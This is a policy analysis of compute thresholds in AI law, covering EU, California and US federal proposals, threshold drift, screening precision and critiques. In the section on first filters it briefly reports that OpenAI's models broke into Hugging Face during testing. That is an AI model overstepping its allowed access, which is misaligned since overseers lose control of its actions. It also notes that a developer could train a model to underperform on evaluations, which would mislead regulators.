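In the model so far, a dangerous capability stays dangerous no matter what other AI models can do, as it does under California's law. The EU's standard, by contrast, is relative to the most advanced AI models.

Under a relative standard, the amount of compute that counts as dangerous can rise while the amount needed for any fixed capability falls. Suppose the largest training run starts at 10^26 operations and grows 4.6-fold a year, which is close to the historical rate. After three years, it is nearly 10^28 operations. If "close to the frontier" means within a factor of ten of the largest run, only models trained with more than about 10^27 operations then count as dangerous.

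| Model trained in year three with | Covered at 10^26? | Dangerous by the absolute standard? | Dangerous by the relative standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 | No | Yes: the law misses it | No |
| 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | No: the law covers it needlessly |
| 2 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The threshold is too high by the absolute standard and too low by the relative one. A law that tries to meet both standards therefore makes both errors, though either standard alone would show only one. The findings that open SB 53 come close to adopting both standards.

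Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that about 34 models will cross 10^26 operations in 2028, while about 15 new models will be within a factor of ten of the largest run to date. More than half of that year's new models above the threshold therefore wouldn't belong there by the relative standard, though by the absolute standard they all might, along with many smaller ones. Kumar and Manning say that the choice between a fixed threshold and one tied to the frontier depends partly on which kind of risk matters.

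#### Improving defences

Danger also depends on how well people can defend themselves. Suppose companies fix their software so quickly that the effective compute a model needs to help an attacker break in quadruples each year. Better methods still triple the effective compute obtained from the same training compute each year, so the training compute needed for a successful attack rises by a third each year, from 10^26 operations to about 2.4 × 10^26 after three years. A model trained only on software with 2 × 10^26 operations would then be above California's threshold but unable to do serious damage.

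Nobody can patch the human body, so defences against a new virus might not improve at all over the same period. The compute needed for help with biological weapons would then still fall to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, and the threshold would miss models that provide that help. If defences improved equally against every harm, they would only slow or reverse the fall in the danger level. When they improve against some harms and not others, the threshold covers too much and too little at the same time.

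### Who gets a capability first, and who gets it later

The two-rate model follows one capability over time, but the largest developers don't stand still while others catch up. Pilz and colleagues describe what happens to everyone at once. They combine the two kinds of progress into a single measure, which they call compute efficiency:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

Hardware progress improves f_h, the function that converts dollars into operations, and algorithmic progress improves f_a, which converts operations into performance. An improvement in either function has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys more performance, so the developers already in front move further ahead. The terms "access effect" and "performance effect" come from *Social and Governance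 Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which applied them to models that learn from less data.

The access effect can be very large. Pilz and colleagues cite the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

With the rates used above, the cost of a capability falls by a factor of 4.2 a year. If a laboratory can reach a dangerous capability today for $100 million, a company can reach it for $1 million in 3.2 years, and a person can reach it for $10,000 in 6.4 years. By the time the company reaches it, $100 million buys the laboratory 100 times as much effective compute as it does today. The laboratory may by then have found a second, more dangerous capability that nobody else can build yet.

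Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and that regulating these developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the interval before others catch up a critical period. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also suggests that frontier developers might use this period to prepare defences. A laboratory could use its best model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. A lead may help less in biology, because even an excellent protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

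The basic argument assumes that each developer's budget stays constant, that everyone has equal access to new methods, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, the largest companies have raised their budgets much faster than others and keep many of their methods secret, both of which widen their lead. On the other hand, a company that publishes a model's parameters immediately ends the critical period for that model. Barnett notes that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so once the parameters are public, others can use the capability without the compute needed to train it.

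### Will small budgets catch up?

Pilz and colleagues expect large developers to keep their advantage unless performance reaches a ceiling. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the advantage over "meek" models, which are trained on a small, fixed budget, will fade even if large developers increase their spending exponentially.

Their argument relies on the diminishing returns in a standard scaling law for loss, where C is again the training compute:

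loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Gundlach and colleagues compare two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 operations. One spends $1,000 on every model. The other increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold. Putting their numbers into the formula gives:

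| Years after the start | Large developer's budget | Small developer's loss | Large developer's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 2.15 | 1.95 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $195 billion | 1.74 | 1.70 | 0.03 |

The gap between the two developers widens for a little over three years and then shrinks. By year ten the large developer spends 336,000 times as much as the small one, but its advantage is less than half what it was at its peak. Its loss is already close to the minimum, so spending more lowers it very little, while free improvements keep lowering the small developer's loss.

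Gundlach and colleagues also give a formula for when the gap is widest:

t = ln[ln(h × a × g) / ln(h × a)] / (α × ln g)

Here g is the yearly growth in the large developer's spending, and α is the exponent in the scaling law, here 0.155. The timing depends strongly on α. With the exponent from an older scaling law, 0.057, the gap keeps widening for nine or ten years. Gundlach and colleagues call the period before the gap closes a "governance window", when rules aimed at a few large companies can still cover the most capable models. According to *AI* (2026), a brief on this research from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the advantage of very large budgets may already have peaked.

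### Where the two arguments disagree

The two arguments reach different conclusions, but both imply that any fixed capability will eventually spread to small developers. Pilz and colleagues also recognise that a ceiling on performance, or quickly diminishing returns, would shrink the leaders' advantage. The arguments differ on whether better performance stays valuable, or dangerous, once everyone performs well.

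*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), a follow-up from the same group at MIT, shows that the answer depends on what we measure. It proves that small and large developers converge on any measure with an upper limit, such as a test score that can't exceed 100%, but a gap remains on most measures without one.

When a task requires many steps and one mistake spoils the result, a model's error rate per step can't fall below zero, so error rates converge. But the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of success is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate, which grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero.

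| | Small developer's error per step | Large developer's error per step | Small developer's task length | Large developer's task length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1% | 0.5% | 69 steps | 138 steps |
| Later | 0.1% | 0.02% | 693 steps | 3,465 steps |

These invented numbers show how both arguments can be right about the same two models. The gap in error rates falls from 0.5 to 0.08 percentage points, so the small developer appears to be catching up, but the gap in task length grows from 69 steps to almost 2,800.

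Fogelson and colleagues find that, under mild conditions, developers converge on a measure without an upper limit only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Very few such measures grow that slowly. When compute grows exponentially, log C grows linearly. If one developer's log C grows twice as fast as another's, it eventually stays about twice as large, and taking the logarithm again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. Performance that grows like log log C therefore leaves a fixed gap between the developers, and performance that grows faster leaves a widening one.

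### The evidence so far

Gundlach and colleagues tested their prediction on a public leaderboard. Among models that cost between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens to use, the top performers quickly approached the best models overall. But prices reflect competition and cheaper ways to run models as well as cheaper training. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap with the best models stayed constant or grew. They call the data inconclusive. They had also predicted that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters would peak around 2027, but the widest gap they observed was in 2023 and 2024.

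Both the access effect and the performance effect appear in the data from Mertens and colleagues. The least compute that major developers needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years. Compute explained 77% of the best model's performance in the earliest period and 88% in the latest, so large compute budgets had become more important for leading the field. Thompson co-wrote both this paper and the one on meek models, but the results here don't clearly favor convergence.

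The frontier result is less certain than the percentages suggest. Mertens and colleagues say the compute of the best models grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Llama 2 took about 8 × 10^23 operations, so GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10^27, roughly nine times the largest total on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. OpenAI has not published a figure, and if the true figure is much lower, compute explains less of the improvement. The data also end in March 2025, before developers had put much compute into reinforcement learning.

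GLM-5.3's lag of 6 to 7 months on the cyber index doesn't answer the question either, because one measurement of the lag can't show whether the gap is closing. Z.ai also wasn't working on a tiny fixed budget, and its model may have learned partly from the outputs of stronger models.

A direct test would track dangerous capabilities at a constant training budget, and no study has done this. Until one does, the best guide is whether a particular harm has an upper limit. Helping a novice through the key steps of making a known pathogen, for example, is a fixed task, so once a model can do it reliably, a better model adds little. Fogelson and colleagues expect such capabilities to reach many small developers, and a threshold that stays at 10^26 operations will miss more and more of these developers.

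Other harms depend on outperforming someone else. An attacker may gain from hitting more targets, working faster, or adapting to a defender who is also using AI. Developers with large training budgets could keep their advantage here indefinitely, so a compute threshold would continue to cover the models used by the most dangerous attackers. Hacking includes both kinds of harm. Small developers may soon be able to exploit a known flaw in an unpatched hospital system, but breaking into a bank defended by a frontier model may still require another frontier model.

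## How well does one compute number work as a first filter?

Developers differ in efficiency and models differ in what they can do, so no compute threshold can perfectly separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Medical screening tests have the same limitation. Doctors give many people a cheap test to decide who needs a slower, more accurate one, and accept that the cheap test will sometimes be wrong. The usefulness of a threshold or a screening test depends on how often it is wrong, in which direction, and the consequences of each mistake.

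### Sensitivity and precision

A threshold that covers too little has low sensitivity, meaning it catches only a small share of the dangerous models. One that covers too much has low precision, meaning only a small share of the models it catches are dangerous.

Suppose developers release 200 models in a year, 20 of them dangerous, and a regulator has to choose between two thresholds.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
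|---|---|---|
| Models caught | 40 | 100 |
| Dangerous models caught | 12 | 18 |
| Dangerous models missed | 8 | 2 |
| Harmless models caught | 28 | 82 |
| Sensitivity | 12/20 = 60% | 18/20 = 90% |
| Precision | 12/40 = 30% | 18/100 = 18% |

Choosing models at random would give a precision of 10%, so both thresholds do better than chance. But only 6 of the 60 models between the two thresholds are dangerous, which is also 10%, so lowering the threshold adds models that are no more likely to be dangerous than models chosen at random.

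Precision also depends on how common dangerous models are. Suppose only 2 of the 200 were dangerous, and the high threshold still caught 60% of dangerous models and the same proportion of harmless ones as before. Its precision would fall from 30% to about 4%. A regulator looking for rare catastrophic risks should therefore expect most of the models it catches to be harmless, even if the filter is good.

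A regulator can estimate precision by examining the models above the threshold. Sensitivity is harder to estimate, because the law gives nobody a reason to examine the models below it. In the example, a regulator using the high threshold could easily believe it had found every dangerous model when it had missed eight. Testing a random sample of the 160 uncovered models would help, but a sample of 20 would contain only one dangerous model on average, and none about a third of the time.

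### What it costs to be caught

Which threshold is better depends on what the law requires of the models it covers. The costs below are invented and include both the developer's and the regulator's.

| Requirement | Cost per model | High threshold, 40 models | Low threshold, 100 models | Extra cost per additional dangerous model caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | $10,000 | $400,000 | $1 million | $100,000 |
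| Evaluation | $1 million | $40 million | $100 million | $10 million |
| Licence | $20 million | $800 million | $2 billion | $200 million |

The last column is the cost of covering 60 more models, divided by the six dangerous ones among them. Suppose each dangerous model that is not covered has a 2% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, an expected loss of $20 million. The low threshold is then worthwhile for evaluations if they prevent at least half of that loss, but it isn't worthwhile for licences. Notifications are so cheap that the low threshold is easy to justify for them, although a notification prevents little harm unless the regulator acts on it.

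The regulator could also evaluate all 100 models above the low threshold first, then require licences only for the 18 found to be dangerous. If every evaluation is correct, this costs $460 million. Requiring licences for all 40 models above the high threshold costs $800 million and covers six fewer dangerous models.

Heim and Koessler reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They argue that a crude measure should trigger only low-cost, reversible requirements, and that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. The US Environmental Protection Agency already uses a simple measure as a first filter. It checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does.

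Some proposals for AI do the opposite and set a lower threshold for the stricter rule. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Jason Matheny of the research organisation RAND suggested a reporting duty at 10^27 operations, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a moratorium on training above 10^24, a threshold a thousand times lower. A lower threshold makes sense if a missed model could cause human extinction, as Miotti and Wasil fear, because the expected damage would outweigh the harm from almost any number of false alarms.

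### How well compute predicts capability

Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute usually lowers a model's loss, a lower loss usually improves its capabilities, and a more capable model usually poses greater risks, but none of these relationships is exact. If each step depends only on the one before it, the correlations multiply, so the correlation between compute and risk is 0.73 if each of the three is 0.9, and 0.34 if each is 0.7.

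Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold spread in efficiency between models at the 10th and 90th percentiles, which gives a rough idea of the first two steps combined. If efficiency follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this spread implies the following chances that the model with more compute is also more capable.

| Difference in training compute | Chance that the model with more compute is more capable |
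|---|---|
| 2 times | 63% |
| 10 times | 87% |
| 100 times | 99% |

Compute is therefore very good for ruling out small models but poor for ranking models close to the threshold. For two models from different developers, the odds are probably worse than those in the table, because the 41-fold spread excludes average differences in efficiency between developers.

This also explains how both defenders and critics of thresholds can find evidence for their view. With the same spread in efficiency, the correlation between compute and capability is about 0.92 among models spread evenly between 10^21 and 10^26 operations, but only about 0.42 among models between 10^25 and 10^26. Defenders tend to look at the whole range, while critics point to pairs of models that used fairly similar amounts of compute.

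Comparing models from different years makes compute look less reliable, because newer models achieve more with each operation. Even among models from the same year and company, the ranking can be wrong. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) gives figures Kaplan used to criticise pre-training loss as a basis for limiting AI development. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, released two months later, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first, even though it scored 137 on a combined measure of capability and o3 scored 149.

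A threshold that counts only pre-training compute, as Heim and Koessler recommend, could lead to the same mistake. The EU and the American states also count reinforcement learning, which should help. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so it is impossible to say how much this would have helped here.

### Hooker's critique

The best-known case against compute thresholds is *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the AI company Cohere. Hooker argues that governments chose the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 without justifying them, and that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain for anyone to do so.

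Small models often beat large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

These comparisons use the number of parameters, but the laws count operations. A small model trained on a lot of data can use almost as much compute as a larger one trained on less. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) lists estimates of 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon 180B and 6.3 × 10^24 for Llama-3 70B. The second figure implies about 15 trillion training tokens. Llama-3 8B would have used about 7.2 × 10^23 operations on the same data, so Falcon had more than 22 times as many parameters but only about five times the compute. At that ratio, the model with less compute should win about a fifth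 of the time if both are equally new. Llama-3 was newer, which should raise its chances.

Hooker's argument about prediction is harder to answer, because scaling laws predict a model's loss fairly well but have a poor record of predicting when a particular ability will appear. Some abilities improve smoothly, as researchers found for code generation across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while others improve erratically. Many published scaling laws also rest on fewer than 100 models. Nobody could have known in advance that danger would begin at 10^26 operations rather than at 10^25 or 10^27.

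Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misunderstands what a threshold is for. Regulators examine the models above it because they don't know which ones are dangerous, so uncertainty is a reason to have a filter. This is a good defence of using a threshold, but it doesn't show which number to choose. In the example of 200 models, a regulator who chose a number without evidence could end up with either threshold, without knowing whether it was missing two dangerous models or eight.

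Hooker also warned that developers could exploit vague definitions of compute. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since settled several questions of definition, including how to count synthetic data. But the thresholds still apply to one model at a time, while many products combine several models with search and other tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a 2026 paper, lists extra compute at run time, distillation and fine-tuning as ways thresholds lose their value.

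The separate American threshold for biology illustrates the problem. Hooker notes that the protein model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without appearing clearly more dangerous than earlier models. A developer could also avoid the threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data. Heim and Koessler also doubt this threshold, because data quality matters more for specialised biology tools and there is little research on how their abilities grow with compute.

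### Does a compute threshold direct attention to the wrong models?

Gupta and colleagues argue that legislators focus on large models and overlook data. A small model can be very good at a narrow task if it has the right data, and users can also supply that data after training. In one of their examples, a model with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 out of 100 at outlining objects in images, while one with 3 billion scored 73.4. They note that the military can use the same capability to select targets.

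Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) adds that thresholds could draw regulators away from harms that existing models cause. In 2024, almost no model was above the American threshold, so a government with few technical staff might have spent its time preparing for future models while current ones spread false information or discriminated against people. Cohere develops language models, so it has a commercial interest in which ones governments regulate, but the concern about staff is reasonable.

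Heim and Koessler agree that most AI regulation should not depend on compute. For example, they would address hiring discrimination with rules for companies that use AI to hire, and copyright with rules for all general-purpose models. They also think liability law should apply regardless of a model's compute. A government can do all of this and still set a compute threshold for catastrophic risks, although the same small team may have to enforce all of it. Kumar and Manning expect the pressure on regulators to increase, because the number of models above any fixed threshold grows faster each year.

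### What a first filter has to do

Capability tests measure something much closer to danger than training compute, but Heim and Koessler argue that they can't replace compute as the first filter, for reasons of timing, cost and verification.

Testers can start evaluating a model partway through training, but before training they can only forecast its abilities, and forecasters disagree widely. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them, so a filter that applied only at release would have come too late. A developer that knows its compute total in advance can secure its systems before training begins.

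Good tests also take a lot of expert work, while a compute total takes only a simple calculation. A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability.

Finally, capability tests are harder for outsiders to check than a compute total. Outsiders may have to rerun the tests, which requires access to the model. A developer could also choose tests that make its model look weak, or train the model to do badly on them. Kaplan sees a similar weakness in pre-training loss, since a developer could make the figure worse without making the model less capable. Cheating on compute is harder, because using less of it with the same methods produces a weaker model.

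In practice, outsiders have also had trouble checking compute. Some of the largest developers own their data centres, so no independent cloud company can confirm their figures. A regulator would need the legal power to inspect a company's records before it could rely on this advantage.

Some apparent improvements to the measure would also make it less useful as a first filter. For example, a threshold could include the compute used to run a model. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that whether a model crosses the threshold would then depend on how people use it. A developer can't know that before training.

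*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches much the same conclusion as Heim and Koessler, describing a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is not independent support. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes prepared at Governor Newsom's request, is more cautious. It calls thresholds in general "often imperfect but necessary" and says policymakers should be able to change what a threshold measures as well as the number it is set at.

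### Who pays if there is no filter?

In 2026, Joshua Achiam argued for moving away from compute thresholds, and Yo Shavit defended them as protection for small models. Both have worked at OpenAI. The dispute resembles one from 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and questioned whether a law should rely on a model's cost and compute instead of its actual risks.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a response to that veto, argues that without a threshold, regulators would have to test every new model for dangerous capabilities. The largest companies could afford this, but many start-ups could not. If chips rent for $2 an hour, a $1 million evaluation adds about 0.7% to the cost of a final training run of 10^26 operations, 7% at 10^25 and 70% at 10^24. At 10^23, the evaluation costs seven times as much as the training.

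Testing every model would also find few additional dangerous ones. In the example of 200 models, evaluating the 100 below the low threshold would cost another $100 million and find two more dangerous models, or $50 million for each. Lowering the threshold from high to low cost only $10 million for each additional dangerous model found.

A law could use a filter other than compute and still avoid testing every model. Transformer considers the number of users, the money spent on a model and its demonstrated impact. It rejects them because they predict performance less well than compute does and because regulators can measure many of them only after release.

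Transformer's argument has two weaknesses. It relies on the most capable models being the ones trained with the most compute, which was a reasonable assumption in 2024 but is less reliable now that Anthropic has advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 operations. It also covers only the first appearance of a dangerous capability. Transformer deliberately leaves aside what happens when smaller models acquire that capability later, at which point the threshold exempts start-ups with dangerous models from testing as well as those with harmless ones.

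## Should the number be raised, lowered or tied to the frontier?

A single threshold can't be raised to exclude harmless models and also lowered to include the dangerous ones it misses. Current proposals disagree about which way to move it. Erben and colleagues have recommended that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, while a California bill introduced on 7 December 2026 would lower the state's from 10^26 to 10^25.

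### The argument for a higher number

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that Erben and colleagues also want the EU to review the threshold periodically, and adds that the compute used for frontier training has doubled about every six months. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, the largest training run in the data used by Kumar and Manning was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 operations, or five times the threshold. By 2025, xAI's Grok-3 had used 46 times the threshold. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would bring that ratio back to about five.

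The best-known US opponent of a 10^25 threshold is David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration. He was responding to a draft federal bill, circulated in Congress by Anthropic, that treats any model above 10^25 operations as a frontier model. In a post on 17 October, he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). On 30 November, he added that leading models take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

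10^27 may be right for the largest models. But according to Sam McCandlish, Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some models below 10^26. For those models, the gap Sacks described is less than tenfold.

The warning about start-ups is correct in the long run. At October's transaction price for H100 chips, a final training run of 10^25 operations costs about $19 million, which is more than most start-ups can spend on one model. If a dollar buys 49% more operations each year, the cost will fall to $1.9 million in just under six years. Legislators would have time to raise the threshold before then, provided someone has the power to do it quickly.

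McCandlish's statement also weakens the case for raising the EU's threshold. The EU wants to cover the most advanced models, but raising the threshold to 10^26 would end automatic coverage of some models that Anthropic describes as advancing the frontier. The Commission could still designate them individually, though it would first have to find out about them.

### The argument for a lower number

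Anthropic says its draft bill reflects proposals it has been making to federal and state lawmakers since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A threshold of 10^25 would cover many Anthropic models that California's law does not currently cover.

A lower threshold doesn't necessarily make a law stricter, though. Anthropic's draft would cover more models than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill whose original version used a threshold of 10^26, but it would give the government less power over each of them. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER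 Act.

The California bill, AB 1, combines a lower threshold with stronger duties. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with tougher enforcement, outside evaluators working inside the companies, and a threshold of 10^25. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that it would extend the state's rules to more companies. Some duties would apply to every developer above the threshold, but the strongest would apply only to those that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, according to *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a page from the office of the bill's author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

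The spending test partly answers Sacks's objection. Under AB 1, a start-up that trained one model with 10^25 operations would have some new duties, but the state would not place an evaluator in its offices.

AB 1 followed California's November review of its AI laws. Mowshowitz says AB 1 carries out the review's recommendations and in some places goes further. The lower threshold may be one of those places, because the recommendations the Governor listed do not include a new compute figure.

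Sacks and Anthropic also seem to have different dangers in mind. Sacks asked whether 10^25 is "still the frontier", which concerns a model's rank among its competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for federal law on the basis of hazards such as biological attacks and loss of human control, which don't depend on rank. So they could agree on how much compute every model used and still disagree about the threshold.

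### A tenfold change lasts about two years

Neither raising nor lowering the threshold would fix the problem for long. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, 77 models will have been trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2026. If the EU raised its threshold to 10^26, only 24 of those models would be above it, but the number would reach 81 by the end of 2028.

Lowering the threshold helps for about the same amount of time. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take fewer than 10^25, the new threshold, after 2.1 years.

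A government that changes its number once will therefore face the same problem again around 2029, or sooner if progress speeds up.

### Who can change the number?

| Law or bill | Threshold | Who can change it | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | European Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | State legislature, by passing a new law | Up or down |
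| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | 10^26 | An under secretary in the US Commerce Department, by regulation | The bill's summary mentions only increases |

#### The European Union

The European Commission has the most flexible power to change its threshold. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, it can do this by a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission must first prepare the act and consult experts from the member states, so the process would probably take most of a year.

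Article 51(3) requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of relevant developments. These two are reasons to move the threshold in opposite directions, and the article doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. It also contains no formula for automatic updates, so the threshold stays at 10^25 until the Commission changes it.

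#### California

California's threshold can change only through a new law. The Department of Technology's yearly advice on how to define a frontier model is first due by 1 January 2027, but the legislature is free to ignore it.

The department's instructions, in section 22757.14 of the California Business and Professions Code, favour a relative standard because they call for a definition that applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". They could support raising the number as training runs grow, or lowering it if models trained with less than 10^26 operations are at the frontier. The department must also follow any definition that Congress adopts, as far as this is consistent with the purposes of California's law, so a federal threshold could also become the state's.

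California has considered letting officials change the number. One version of SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a new state agency set the compute threshold from 2027, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. As of July 2025, SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation so that the law would keep up with technology, according to the committee's analysis that month. By September the legislature had removed this power in response to opponents, according to a later analysis.

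SB 53 took effect in January 2026, about three months after the governor signed it. If AB 1 follows the same schedule, its lower threshold will apply from January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations when Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill would take about 3 × 10^25 by then. AB 1 would still cover new models with that capability, but only for about another year.

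#### Congress

The original FRONTIER Act would allow changes to its threshold without a new law, but apparently in only one direction. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed it on 23 July 2026 as a bill focused on the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, also used 10^26 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

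The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but it does not mention a power to lower them. The Under Secretary would have to choose thresholds that cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. If better methods let a small training run produce a catastrophic capability, covering its developer would require a lower compute threshold, but the Under Secretary could only raise it.

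A rule like this would appeal to companies, since a developer below the threshold would know that a regulator couldn't later bring it under the law by changing the number. But the rule only helps when the threshold covers too much. The July version would also have stopped states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, so California could not have applied such requirements to developers the threshold missed.

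Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California could keep a lower threshold even if Congress chose 10^26.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so setting its threshold too low would delay harmless models. The SAFE AI Act would embed government evaluators in AI companies and let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, limit how fast a model's capabilities or the inputs to its development may grow. Such a limit could involve compute, but it would restrict what a company may do, whereas a compute threshold only determines which companies the law covers.

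Hashim and colleagues don't give a compute threshold for any of the three bills. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, doesn't give one for the SAFE AI Act either, although Jacobs promises that the law is "built to adapt as the technology changes". Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three a year, it will fall about fivefold in that time. Any threshold Congress wrote into the law would therefore be out of date before most of the measures took effect, unless officials could change it.

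### Could the number update itself?

Legislators could avoid these delays by putting a formula in the law, so that the threshold changes every year without a new vote or regulation. Several formulas are possible, but each depends on a number that is hard to know.

#### A schedule

The simplest formula multiplies the threshold by a fixed rate every year:

threshold after t years = starting threshold × r^t

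The threshold rises if r is greater than one and falls if r is less than one. A developer can look up the threshold for any future year before planning a training run, which is an advantage over leaving the decision to officials.

The difficulty is choosing r. Suppose the EU wanted its threshold to grow at the same rate as the total computing power used for AI. Kumar and Manning considered two estimates of that growth, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold a year. Starting from 10^25, the threshold after three years would be:

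- at 3.4-fold a year: 10^25 × 3.4^3 ≈ 3.9 × 10^26
- at 6.3-fold a year: 10^25 × 6.3^3 ≈ 2.5 × 10^27

A model trained with 10^27 operations would be well above the first threshold and well below the second. The error compounds, so a schedule that expired after two years would do less damage. The two estimates would then differ by a factor of 3.4 instead of 6.4.

California might instead want to lower its threshold on a schedule, to keep up with better training methods. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability halves each year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 should be about 1.3 × 10^25 after three years. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 4.5 each year, the threshold should be about 1.1 × 10^24 after three years.

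If the threshold falls on a schedule, lawmakers must also decide whether each lower threshold applies to models already released. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could be below the threshold at release and above it a year later, even though the model hasn't changed. If the law exempts it, the developer of a new model trained with the same compute has duties that the older model's developer doesn't. If the law covers it, the developer may already have published its parameters and be unable to withdraw them.

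#### Effective compute

Legislators could also keep the threshold constant and adjust each model's compute for better methods. The law would count effective compute, C × g^t, where C is the number of operations used in training, g is the factor by which efficiency grows each year, and t is the number of years since a reference date. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 effective operations, the reference date is December 2026, and a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations in December 2028. Whether the law covers the model depends on whose estimate of g the regulator uses, because the model reaches the threshold only if g is at least about 2.24.

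| Estimate of the yearly gain | Effective compute after two years | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 (Patel and Han) | 7.2 × 10^25 | No |
| 2.7 (Ho and colleagues, central estimate) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 6.4 (Ho and colleagues, upper end) | 8.2 × 10^26 | Yes |

A developer close to the threshold would have good reason to challenge the estimate in court, and the published research could support either side.

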